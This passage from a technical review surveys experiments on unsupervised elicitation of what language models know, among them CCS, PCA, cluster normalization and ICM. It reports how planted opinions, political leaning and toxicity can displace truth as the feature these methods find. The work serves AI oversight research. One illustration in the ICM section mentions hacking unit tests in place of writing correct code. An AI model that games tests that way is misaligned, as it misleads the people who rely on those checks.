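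The compression account has held up less well than the contrast between the two kinds of error. It implies that truth should gain more of an advantage as the false rule takes longer to describe. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so longer false rules did not increase the advantage of truth. In an earlier version of the paper, an experiment that applied several false rules at random had seemed to support the account. Adding a second false rule raised the common measure from 47% to 79%, but the correct share stayed at 48%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the motivation for the work.

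The results did depend on whether a model could predict the particular error. In one set of runs, each false answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets, chosen by the last digit of one of the numbers. The models could learn this rule, and the correct share fell to 43–45%. When the error depended on every number in the problem, no model learned the rule, and the share was 53–56%. However, in the first case the correct answer still beat the specific false answer by about two to one. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved toward the false system or had only become less sure of the correct one.

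The single-constant rule in the earlier test is also an exception to the main result. One consistent false rule can remove the advantage of truth, but with this rule truth kept an advantage, with a correct share of 55.6%. The rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference.

### Scale in the controlled experiments

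Krestnikov repeated the comparison on new problems with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, keeping the number of training steps the same. The table gives the correct solution's percentage share for problems whose solutions were all equally long. Copying frequencies would give between 50% and 51.3% on these problems. The last column is for models trained only on correct solutions, which would ideally score 100%.

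| Parameters | Design | Random errors | One false rule | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | GPT-2 | 15.1 | 49.4 | not run |
| 26 million | GPT-2 | 40.4 | 51.2 | not run |
| 86 million | GPT-2 | 45.5 | 52.4 | 91.0 |
| 413 million | GPT-2 | 51.2 | 50.5 | 93.8 |
| 418 million | Qwen3 | 56.8 | 50.2 | 97.9 |
| 1.12 billion | Qwen3 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 98.1 |
| 3.08 billion | Qwen3 | 56.6 | 49.3 | 99.0 |

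Most of the rise in the column for random errors has causes other than a preference for truth that grows with scale. A small model that has not learned the mathematics gives some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, which lowers its score whether or not it prefers the truth. The share rises clearly above what copying would give, from 51.2% to 56.8%, between two models of nearly the same size but different design. Among the Qwen3 models, the share barely changed as the number of parameters grew more than sevenfold.

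With one false rule, the share stayed within about two points of 50% while the number of parameters grew almost 900-fold. A model that had learned neither system could also score 50%, but the last column makes this unlikely for the larger models. They more likely learned both systems and, even as size increased, gave each the weight it had in the training text.

The short training weakens this comparison. Every model in the table trained for 5,000 steps, which is less than half of one pass through the data. A large model might separate the two systems with longer training, but Krestnikov's runs do not test this.

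### Text that gives clues about the writer

In Krestnikov's text, nothing before the answer shows whether a correct or a false solution will follow. Burns's argument relied on text that does give clues, because true sentences tend to follow other true ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that false statements cluster in the same way, and reports some support from a set of annotated news articles. Two events from the same article were both marked as definitely not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. Such events made up only about 2% of the total, so the clue is small.

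To test what this clustering does, Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small transformers on sequences of two facts, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with a nationality. In 99% of sequences both facts were correct, and in the rest both answers were random. A model can predict the second answer better if it distinguishes the two kinds of sequence. This lowers its average loss on that answer by at most 1 bit, when half of the sequences are true, and by only about 0.08 bits when 99% are true and there are many possible answers.

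The models memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but a linear probe could not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches. By then the models had also become less confident about the second answer when the first was wrong.

A simplified version of the model shows how this works:

1. The model recalls the answer it has memorized for the first subject.
2. It subtracts the answer that the text actually gives. If they match, they largely cancel and leave a small remainder. If not, the remainder is larger.
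3. A standard rescaling step turns this difference in size into a difference in direction, which a linear probe can read. The same step makes the next prediction sharper after a true statement than after a false one.

This is good evidence that text prediction can produce a truth-like feature without labels. However, the feature in this mechanism tracks agreement with what the model has memorized. Ravfogel and colleagues define truth as the answer that is frequent in training, so a myth repeated in most of the text would count as true.

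They also varied model size. A feature that separated true from false appeared in models with one, two or three layers, and in most combinations of model width and number of facts, though not at the smallest width. It also appeared in models with two, five and nine layers trained on sentences from a dataset of real-world facts. But the false answers were random in every case, so larger models had no second system to learn. The results suggest that a truth feature needs more training to appear than memorizing the facts does, but they don't show whether it would stand out if the false answers also formed a coherent system.

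Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, included a coherent rival to truth in their training text. The text consisted of equations, each beginning with the name of the agent who wrote it. Every operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose one at random to count as true. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20%. They call each of these groups a persona.

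A four-layer transformer trained on these equations learned to group the agents. For an operator that had not appeared with a given agent in training, the model gave high probability to the true meaning if the agent was truthful and did the reverse if the agent was untruthful. In a second version of the text, where the agents were truthful about different operators and did not form groups, the model showed no clear pattern.

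Joshi and colleagues then tested whether the model computed both the true and the false answer or only one. They trained supervised probes to read each answer from the activations just before the model gave its own. The probes found the true answer 92–100% of the time and the false one 79–96%, depending on the agent. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. So the model computed both answers whether or not the agent was truthful.

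The experiment supports the view that models represent several stances and choose among them according to the writer, but it gives no reason to expect truth to be the most salient one. In the simplest version, which has two agents of each kind, the data would be the same if the labels "true" and "false" were swapped. Joshi and colleagues also made the two answers equally hard to compute, and left open whether true answers are simpler in real text. They did not vary the size of the model.

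### Few stances and no unanswered questions

None of these experiments included more than one coherent false system, so they can test whether a larger model drops a rival but not whether it acquires new ones, as Farquhar and colleagues expect it to. None of them used a label-free method such as CCS either. Krestnikov measured the models' output probabilities, and the others mainly used probes trained with correct labels, so these experiments don't test salience in the sense that matters for elicitation.

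The false systems are also more isolated than real misconceptions, which conflict with many facts. Those conflicts might give truth an advantage that it lacks against an isolated false rule. Krestnikov found a hint of this. When the problems tied the false rule to checks in other areas of mathematics, the smallest model gave the correct solution a higher probability in 71% of pairs, compared with 47% without the checks. The only measure available for this test is the one that vote splitting can inflate, so the effect may be smaller than it looks.

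The most important limitation for Burns's argument is that these texts included correct answers to every kind of question. The models had to extend a known method to new numbers or new combinations, but never had to work out something that no writer in the text knew. Joshi and colleagues note that, under their hypothesis, a model could not generalize to contexts in which it had seen no truthful statements. If that is right, a persona learned from accurate writers would not extend to subjects on which no writer is accurate. Burns's hypothetical model would need another way to find the truth on those subjects, and no toy language has yet included one.

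## Experiments that plant a rival feature or opinion

Researchers cannot count the stances that a large model learned from internet text, but they can add a feature whose value they know, such as a word or a character's opinion, to every question. They then run a label-free method and score its answers against both the correct answers and the planted feature. If they set the planted feature at random, it agrees with the correct answer about half the time, so a probe that scores near 100% on one must score near 50% on the other.

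Farquhar and colleagues introduced this kind of test with Chinchilla, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL (T5-11B further trained to follow instructions). They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts the differences within contrast pairs into two clusters. A probe with random weights served as a floor, and a probe trained on the correct labels served as a ceiling. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, which showed how often the same method found different features. Burns and colleagues had reported only the CCS probe with the lowest loss.

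### Random words and a stated opinion

The simplest test used IMDb movie reviews, which the model had to judge positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random after the label at the end of each prompt. In Chinchilla, the accuracy of every label-free method on the reviews fell to chance. PCA and k-means identified the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed from one another only in their starting weights.

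The added word was not always the most salient feature. On DBpedia's topic questions, the correct answer lay along the top principal component of Chinchilla's activations and the added word along the next one. PCA and k-means continued to give mostly correct answers, while CCS sometimes found the correct answer and sometimes the added word.

Few real datasets contain random words like "Banana", so the next test used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, Alice's verdict (chosen at random) and the words "I think it is", followed by the label. Stating her verdict once was enough to make the methods track it in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, so Farquhar and colleagues stated it five times to get a similar effect.

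They acknowledged that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. A probe that detected only whether the label was the same word as her verdict would have produced the same results. Such a feature passes the consistency check, because if "positive" matches her verdict then "negative" does not.

Because of the prompt's wording, the probes may instead have picked up the model's prediction of the next word, as the critic of Burns suspected CCS would. If everyone copies Alice, a good text predictor should expect her verdict after "I think it is". The method gave the wrong answer either way, but this possibility weakens the experiment's evidence that models represent a character's beliefs as a separate stance.

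### How the rival gets in, and one way to remove it

A word such as "Banana" can mislead these methods even though it appears in both texts of a contrast pair, so subtracting one text's activations from the other's should cancel it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, attributes this to combinations of features like the XORs described earlier. If the model represents "positive" slightly differently before "Banana" than before "Shed", the word affects the difference between the two texts.

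Suppose that along one direction the difference between the "positive" and "negative" texts is 3 for every review with "Banana" and 1 for every review with "Shed" (the numbers are invented). The usual normalization subtracts the overall average, 2, and leaves +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose also that along another direction the difference is +0.5 for good reviews and −0.5 for bad ones. Both directions divide the reviews into two groups and satisfy the consistency check, but the variance along the word direction is four times as large. PCA therefore picks the word direction, and Laurito and colleagues show that the CCS loss also favors high-variance directions.

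The proposed remedy, cluster normalization, first groups the questions by the average activation of the two texts in each pair. A word that appears in both texts stands out in this average, while truth should cancel out because one text is true and the other false. The method then subtracts each group's average. In the example, the word direction becomes 3 − 3 = 0 for "Banana" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "Shed", while the ±0.5 for the quality of the review remains.

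The same step works on a stated opinion. Among reviews that Alice calls positive, agreeing with her means ending with "positive", so subtracting the group's average removes both the agreement and the ending. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the correct answers in Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Planted feature | Method | Usual normalization | Cluster normalization | Probe trained on correct labels |
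|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Results were similar on most of five other models, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, though Phi-2 did worse with cluster normalization in the opinion test. Cluster normalization works well when the rival divides the data into clear groups, but probes using it still scored 8 to 17 points below the supervised probe. It also helped PCA very little when the rival was Alice's opinion.

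Another weakness of the idea is that the clusters could form around the right answer, which is a property of the review just as Alice's opinion is. If the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, every "positive" text in the first cluster would be true, and subtracting the average would remove truth along with the label. Laurito and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the clusters don't form this way, though it seemed to hold in their tests. It might hold less well in larger models if those models work out the right answer more clearly before they reach the label, but Laurito and colleagues did not test this.

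Cluster normalization also cannot distinguish what a model knows from what it would expect a person or character to say. Simulated human answers are as consistent as true ones, so the method has no basis for removing one and keeping the other. Laurito and colleagues say they have not solved this problem.

### Prompts that change what stands out

Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts without a planted feature, such as the instruction on TruthfulQA, described earlier, to read each question literally. They copied it word for word from TruthfulQA's creators so that nobody could suspect them of designing a prompt to get this result. Presenting the instruction as one given to a Professor Smith also improved accuracy on Chinchilla. On T5-11B, most methods stayed at chance with every prompt.

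Laurito and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another dataset with many common misconceptions, because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. PCA scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with either version of the instruction. CCS rose from 66% to 73% with the instruction alone and to 76% with the professor added. A probe trained on correct labels scored 81% with all three prompts.

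The constant 81% suggests that the activations contained about the same information about truth under every prompt, and that the instruction made this information easier to find without labels. The model's own answers did not improve. They were 72% accurate with the plain prompt, 71% with the instruction and 65% with the professor.

Farquhar and colleagues see this sensitivity as a reason to distrust the methods, since a method that found what a model knows should not depend on whether the prompt tells the model to read literally. But the result also supports Burns's proposal to use prompts to make truth easier to find. PCA came within two points of the supervised probe after a prompt change that a developer could reasonably make without labels. On superhuman questions, though, nobody could check whether the change had helped.

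Farquhar and colleagues also use PCA to argue that better consistency checks will not help. PCA and k-means gave similar answers to CCS, and when there was no planted feature, they did as well as CCS or better at most layers of Chinchilla. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that the methods' results depend mostly on the contrast pairs, and that methods with quite different motivations may have the same problems.

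The inference is reasonable for other methods that look for prominent directions in the activations of contrast pairs. It is weaker for a method such as ICM, which searches over a model's predictions and compares many examples with each other. Farquhar and colleagues did not test any such method.

### Rivals in math, politics and news comments

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in February 2026, including prompting with no examples, prompting with the model's own labels as examples, CCS, PCA, and probes trained on an easy task with known answers. They ran the tests with rival features on the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

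One set of tests used grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each prompt contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem, and the task was to say whether the first was better. Canavan and colleagues gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, a feature unrelated to its correctness. In one version, a professor had supposedly given the same answer as that solution. In another, the solution had extra exclamation points, question marks and periods. In a third, it was written in the past or future tense.

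The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 when the tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three to the model, followed by punctuation and then tense. This ranking is plausible, but they inferred it from the drops in accuracy, without a separate measure of salience, so it cannot also explain those drops.

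Unlike punctuation, a professor's answer is evidence. Professors are usually right about grade-school math, and nothing in a single prompt indicates that this one is right only half the time, so it is sensible for a model to give the answer some weight. Part of the drop may therefore reflect reasonable trust in an expert rather than a method that has picked out the wrong feature, and the test cannot separate the two. Even reasonable trust is a problem for elicitation, which aims to learn what the model would conclude for itself.

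The other two datasets contain rival features that nobody planted. One is LIAR, the collection of PolitiFact statements. Nearly every method followed political leaning on LIAR, possibly because the model did not know the facts.

Lack of knowledge is less likely to explain the results on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites that people have rated for toxicity, sexual explicitness and other qualities. An 8-billion-parameter model can presumably recognize sexual language. Canavan and colleagues turned each rating into a claim, such as that a comment is sexually explicit, and had the methods label it true or false. When the prompt was about explicitness, the labels from every method except the form of prompting that reuses the model's own labels matched the toxicity ratings about as well as the explicitness ratings, or better.

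On Civil Comments, the label-free methods answered a different question from the one in the prompt. The rival judgment, "this comment is toxic", may be true, but a prominent yes/no feature of a text need not match whether the particular claim being tested is true. The result is relevant to ordinary uses of unsupervised elicitation, where a developer wants a specific judgment and the data contain several related ones.

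### Choosing among many probes

If truth is present but not the most salient feature, one could extract many features and combine them in the hope that truth is among them. Canavan and colleagues tried this with ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the top principal components. They scored each claim with a weighted sum of all the probes' scores.

One way to choose the weights uses no labels. Each probe has an arbitrary sign, as in CCS, so adding the probes without correcting their signs would make them cancel. The procedure therefore adds them one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and otherwise a weight of −1, which flips its answers. Like a majority vote, this helps if the probes' errors are scattered, but if many probes track the same rival, the ensemble would track it too.

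The other way uses easy labels. Canavan and colleagues scored every probe on simple statements comparing two numbers, where the answers are known. The score was the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe's weight is proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one with an AUROC of 0.5. But if the other 255 probes in an ensemble all had an AUROC of 0.5, the good probe would have only 18% of the total weight.

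This resembles Burns's plan to list the candidates and choose among them with a few bits of information. Easy labels should be able to exclude political leaning, because it has nothing to do with comparing numbers. The ensembles of principal components did avoid the political rival on LIAR, but not the toxicity rival on Civil Comments, as Canavan and colleagues note in their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). The test differs slightly from Burns's procedure, because principal components are only directions of high variance and truth may be spread over several of them. Easy labels also cannot exclude a human simulator, as explained earlier.

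They also trained single probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. These probes and the ensembles sometimes outperformed the older methods, but not reliably. They also scaled the scores of every probe in an ensemble to the same variance, so that a few high-variance directions could not dominate, but this made the results worse in the test with the professor's opinion.

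Cluster normalization did not appreciably help CCS or PCA against the professor either. In Laurito and colleagues' experiments, Alice had only two possible verdicts, so the questions fell into two groups. The professor names a different number for almost every problem, so the problems may not cluster clearly by which solution that number matches. If so, cluster normalization is likely to work best on rival features that are written into the text in the same form each time, which a careful developer might also notice and delete.

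### Confident answers where there is no fact

The remaining test by Canavan and colleagues concerns confidence, and it bears on Burns's idea that a simulated human would be unsure about questions too hard for people. They mixed solutions to GSM8K math problems with political claims about values, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. They used another model to rewrite the political claims to remove anything that could be objectively marked correct or incorrect. A good method should score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low, and value claims in between. The test used Llama 3.1 70B.

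They measured two things. One was the AUROC on the math problems alone. The other, which they call relative confidence, compares how widely the scores spread on the two kinds of question:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here G stands for the scores on the math problems and P for those on the political claims. Var is the variance of a set of scores and μ its average. The denominator is the variance of a mixture containing equal numbers of both. For example, suppose a method gives every correct solution a score of 1 and every incorrect one −1, in equal numbers. Its AUROC is perfect, and its relative confidence depends only on what it does with the value claims:

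| Scores on the value claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| All 2 | 33% |

Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the math problems, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the average scores on the math problems and the value claims are equal, a relative confidence below 60% means that the spread of scores on the value claims was more than about 80% of the spread on the math. A supervised probe that Canavan and colleagues trained to output 0.5 on value claims did well on both measures, so the activations contained enough information to treat the two kinds of question differently.

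The last row of the table shows that a low figure can have another cause. If a method gives every value claim the same extreme score, as CCS did, it has only learned to tell politics from math, and its scores don't reflect an opinion on any of the claims. Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing two such different datasets is unrealistic and caused some methods to sort examples by dataset.

The prompting method that reuses its own labels was also overconfident in the ordinary sense. On questions without a right answer, it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct, treating one side's coherent stance as fact. The political stance did not displace the truth, since the same run still ranked the math solutions well. But someone who saw only the scores could not tell which ones reflected facts and which reflected the political stance.

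This finding weakens one part of Burns's test because it shows that a feature can give confident answers that don't reflect knowledge. The CCS loss may even cause the problem, since its confidence term penalizes uncertain answers on every training example, including those where uncertainty is right.

Burns wanted questions on which people have no opinion, but many people have strong opinions about gun rights. Testing his prediction would require factual questions that the model can answer and the people it simulates cannot, to see whether "what a human would say" falls near 50/50. Canavan and colleagues did not include such questions, so this side of the test remains open.

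### An implied opinion and the size of the model

In the experiments with Alice and the professor, the prompt included the rival's answer. Burns had acknowledged that such rivals were possible. The results show that truth can lose to them, but not how many rivals a model represents consistently across questions. Canavan and colleagues studied political leaning and toxicity without planting them, but chose datasets where they had reason to expect them to interfere. Neither approach shows how often truth would lose on a typical task.

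One experiment by Farquhar and colleagues comes closer to testing a rival that the model must work out for itself. In the DBpedia task, Alice answers a few example questions correctly but, as in the earlier table, never calls anything a company. The model then gets a new text without her answer. Half of the new texts are about companies.

On the company questions, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give, and the rest mostly gave the correct one. CCS was fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave correct answers on all topics, but the activations formed four clusters, split by correct answer and by whether the text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues took these clusters as a sign that PCA and k-means could easily have failed to find the correct answers.

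There was no stated verdict, so the probe could not have produced this result by comparing the label with one. But the feature it found could still be "the right answer, reversed for companies", with no representation of Alice as a person. On this data, that feature and one that represents Alice are equivalent for elicitation. They would differ only in whether the same feature appeared in other prompts about her.

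When Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, no CCS probe chose Alice's view, and PCA was right on every company question. They also could not reproduce the effect on two other models. But the models' own answers did follow her. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the company questions fell from 96% when Alice answered the examples correctly to 39% when she avoided companies, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 97% to 17%. Here a method without labels recovered the right answers from a model whose output was often wrong, as Burns had hoped. This was a clearer success than his own experiment with wrongly answered examples.

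They consider model size the most likely reason for the difference. In Mistral-7B, Alice's implied view was much less prominent in the activations than the correct choice, whereas in Chinchilla, which has ten times as many parameters, the two were close enough in prominence to compete. If that is right, scale made a rival stance more salient relative to truth, as Farquhar and colleagues predict. The table compares the results using the usual normalization.

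| Model | Parameters | Alice's stated opinion | Alice's implied opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | CCS near chance on average, few probes follow her | No CCS probe follows her |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | Label-free methods follow her after one statement | Methods fail to learn the task properly |
| T5-FLAN-XXL | 11 billion | Methods follow her after about five statements | Methods give correct answers |
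| Chinchilla | 70 billion | Label-free methods follow her after one statement | Almost half of CCS probes follow her, PCA and k-means mostly do not |

The evidence for an effect of size is weak. Different developers trained Mistral-7B and Chinchilla on different text. Farquhar and colleagues took activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, while Laurito and colleagues took them from three-quarters of the way through Mistral-7B. Laurito and colleagues did not test their explanation on a larger model. The stated-opinion column also shows no steady trend with size, since T5-11B behaved much like Chinchilla. The two T5 models are the same size, so the difference between them comes from instruction training.

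In one experiment, Canavan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on telling harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. A probe trained only on labeled number comparisons had an AUROC of 0.67 on the 8B model and 0.87 on the 70B model. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the training sequences were harmless. Performance was low even with a balanced training set, which they attribute partly to rival features such as text length. The probe's improvement from 8B to 70B suggests that a truth direction learned on easy statements carries over better in the larger model. But the probe was trained with labels, so its improvement is better evidence of how the model represents truth than of whether truth stands out.

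More than half of the harmless command sequences included steps written by a weaker model, and none of the malicious ones did. A probe could have used the difference in style to tell them apart, and a larger model may be better at detecting it.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have planted the same rivals in several sizes of one model family. Such a study would have to compare label-free and supervised probes at each size, because a larger model's better knowledge could raise both scores even as the rival became more salient relative to truth.

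## Experiments that search for the most coherent labels

The label-free methods in the previous section mostly look for a direction in a model's activations. ICM instead uses the model's predictions, checking how well each example's label can be predicted from the labels of the others. Wen and colleagues offered it as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues, who had shown that many features besides truth pass a consistency check. Mutual predictability is a harder test to pass. For example, a base model given a few dozen labels based on whether each question has an even number of words would probably not infer the rule. But it could predict labels based on a popular myth or a character's views, because knowing these helps a model predict text.

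### The score and the search

ICM gives a score to any set of labels:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is the sum of logarithms defined earlier. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks the logical check. For two responses to one request, for example, A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The weight α started at 50. When the search rejected too many labels, Wen and colleagues lowered it to 30 or 20 without using any correct answers.

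Without the check, the search can give every example the same label, because after forty "True" labels in a row a language model predicts another "True". This happened rarely on TruthfulQA but almost every time on Alpaca, a dataset in which people ranked paired responses to user requests by helpfulness and harmlessness.

Fifty examples have more than a quadrillion possible labelings, so ICM searches for a good one instead of scoring them all:

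1. The search gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, preferring one that shares a check with an example it has already labeled. It can also return to a labeled example and change the label.
3. The model gives this example whichever label it finds most likely after reading all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the search compares the consistent ways of labeling the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
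5. If the total score has risen, the search keeps the change. If it has fallen by d, the search keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

Under the published formula, the temperature T drops to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and the label does not change the probabilities of the other labels. Adding it changes the score by 50 × ln 0.9, or −5.3. The search would keep the label 59% of the time at the first step but less than 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Late in the search, it keeps a new label mainly if that label makes the others easier to predict.

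Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of contradictory statements. One pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The other is that hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The check requires opposite labels within each pair, so only four of the sixteen possible labelings pass. Wen and colleagues give no probabilities, so those in the table are invented. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

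| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.98 | −0.08 | 4 | −8.0 |

The top two rows are mirror images, and the check treats them alike. The CCS loss has the same symmetry, which Burns and colleagues resolved using test accuracy. ICM does not need that step because its labels are words the model understands. Training on text about honesty leads a base model to assign a higher probability to "honesty is more harmless than lying: True" than to the reverse.

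In the last row, the contradictory labeling gets the best score because each contradiction subtracts one point while predictability has a weight of 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so they made the search repair them directly.

### Accuracy against correct labels

Wen and colleagues used ICM's labels to train or prompt Llama 3.1 base models, then tested the models on new examples. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. The figures are from the January 2026 version of their paper.

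| Task | ICM | Correct labels | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% | 81.9% |
| GSM8K solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 75.1% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 53.0% | 65.2% |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on the first three tasks and beat CCS by at least 10 points wherever Wen and colleagues compared them. Alpaca is a different kind of test because its answer key is a majority vote of four people. A method that perfectly recovered informed human opinion would therefore get a perfect score.

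Wen and colleagues also made sets of labels with the same number of errors as ICM's, but placed at random. ICM's labels always worked better as examples in a prompt. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, ICM's errors would follow a pattern the model recognizes, which would make them harder to notice than random errors.

In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They first labeled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", using a variant of ICM that measures predictability by fine-tuning. This variant trains a copy of the model on most of the labeled data and uses the copy to relabel the rest. They then trained a reward model, which scores answers, on these labels, and trained the assistant to earn high scores. They trained a second assistant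 the same way, but with a reward model trained on production-grade human labels.

A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants, and they did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code, where answers are most clearly right or wrong. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels for math and code were of higher quality. These results are good evidence that ICM works at commercial scale but weak evidence about truth, because the scores are only another reward model's ratings.

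When ICM failed on the sun poems, it presumably labeled them by the model's own standard of quality instead. Those labels could have been highly coherent, so the score alone would not have revealed the failure.

### Two comparisons of model size

On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than the correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues concluded that ICM improves as base models become more capable. The TruthfulQA comparison is the most direct evidence from ICM that truth becomes easier to find with scale.

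The result shows that ICM did not settle on popular misconceptions at 70 billion parameters. But TruthfulQA, like other benchmarks that people can answer, cannot distinguish at either size between the truth and a human simulator that gives the answers a well-informed person would give.

Another problem is the check used on TruthfulQA, which Wen and colleagues describe as the rule that two different answers cannot both be true. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check actually used the answer key. Two answers to one question had to get the same label if the key labelled them the same, and opposite labels otherwise.

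Their example question is which is the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government, and the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The answer key gives all four the same label, so a model that knows London is a capital can reject all four, even if it is unsure about the rest. If a model had an independent 30% chance of being sure about each of four answers, it would be sure about at least one on 76% of questions.

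This leak probably doesn't explain most of ICM's score, because removing the check made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. But the difference between the two model sizes was also moderate, and Wen and colleagues did not report a size comparison without the leak.

They also compared reward models based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet. Sonnet is the stronger model, but it also belongs to a later generation, so size is not the only difference. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy with ICM rose from 0.63 for Haiku to 0.74 for Sonnet when they trained on 512 pairs of responses, and from 0.69 to 0.79 with 5,000 pairs.

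Compared with human labels, ICM showed the opposite trend. With 5,000 pairs, it did slightly better than human labels on Haiku but worse on Sonnet. Most of the Sonnet deficit came from two hard test sets, where nearly every reward model scored close to chance but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. Wen and colleagues think ICM is limited by what the base model can already do, whereas good labels can also teach the model something new. They still expect ICM to do better than human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the task.

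As models improved, ICM closed the gap to supervised training on one benchmark and fell behind on another. Neither trend shows the effect of salience alone, because the gap depends on how readily the search finds the right stance and on how much a model learns from labels, and both may change with scale.

### A task on which the model beats people

Guessing an author's gender is a better test than TruthfulQA of whether ICM recovers the truth or human opinion. If ICM had recovered what the five annotators would say, it would have scored about 60% instead of 79.7%. The annotators did even worse on the training pairs (53.8%) than on the test pairs. This task is the clearest case in which the most coherent labels were more accurate than human judgment.

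The task is still easier than the case Burns had in mind. Bloggers often mention whether they are men or women, so a base model could learn from its training text how writing style and subject relate to gender. People do badly at the task because they have not read millions of blogs. Burns's hypothetical model, by contrast, would know things that no one had written down. The task is also easier because it contained no coherent false stance that the model might have preferred.

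The model may also have needed little help. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% accuracy from a plain prompt, compared with about 65% in the original experiment. They were not sure why their results differed, but noticed that the original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. A prompt with many correct labels reached about 78%, only three points above the plain prompt, so there was little hidden knowledge left to find.

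When they ran the published ICM code on this task, label accuracy rose to about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched those in the paper. The gender result therefore needs an independent replication before it can count as strong evidence. It also comes from a single model size, so it can't show whether the effect changes with scale.

### How much of the result comes from coherence

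Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM account for its performance, using the same datasets and similar settings. None of their methods calculated mutual predictability.

The simplest method was to prompt the model with a few randomly labeled examples. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its score with correct labels. Across the three main benchmarks, random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between a plain prompt and a prompt with many correct labels. Random labels don't indicate which answers are right, so this part of the improvement must come from showing the model what kind of task it faces.

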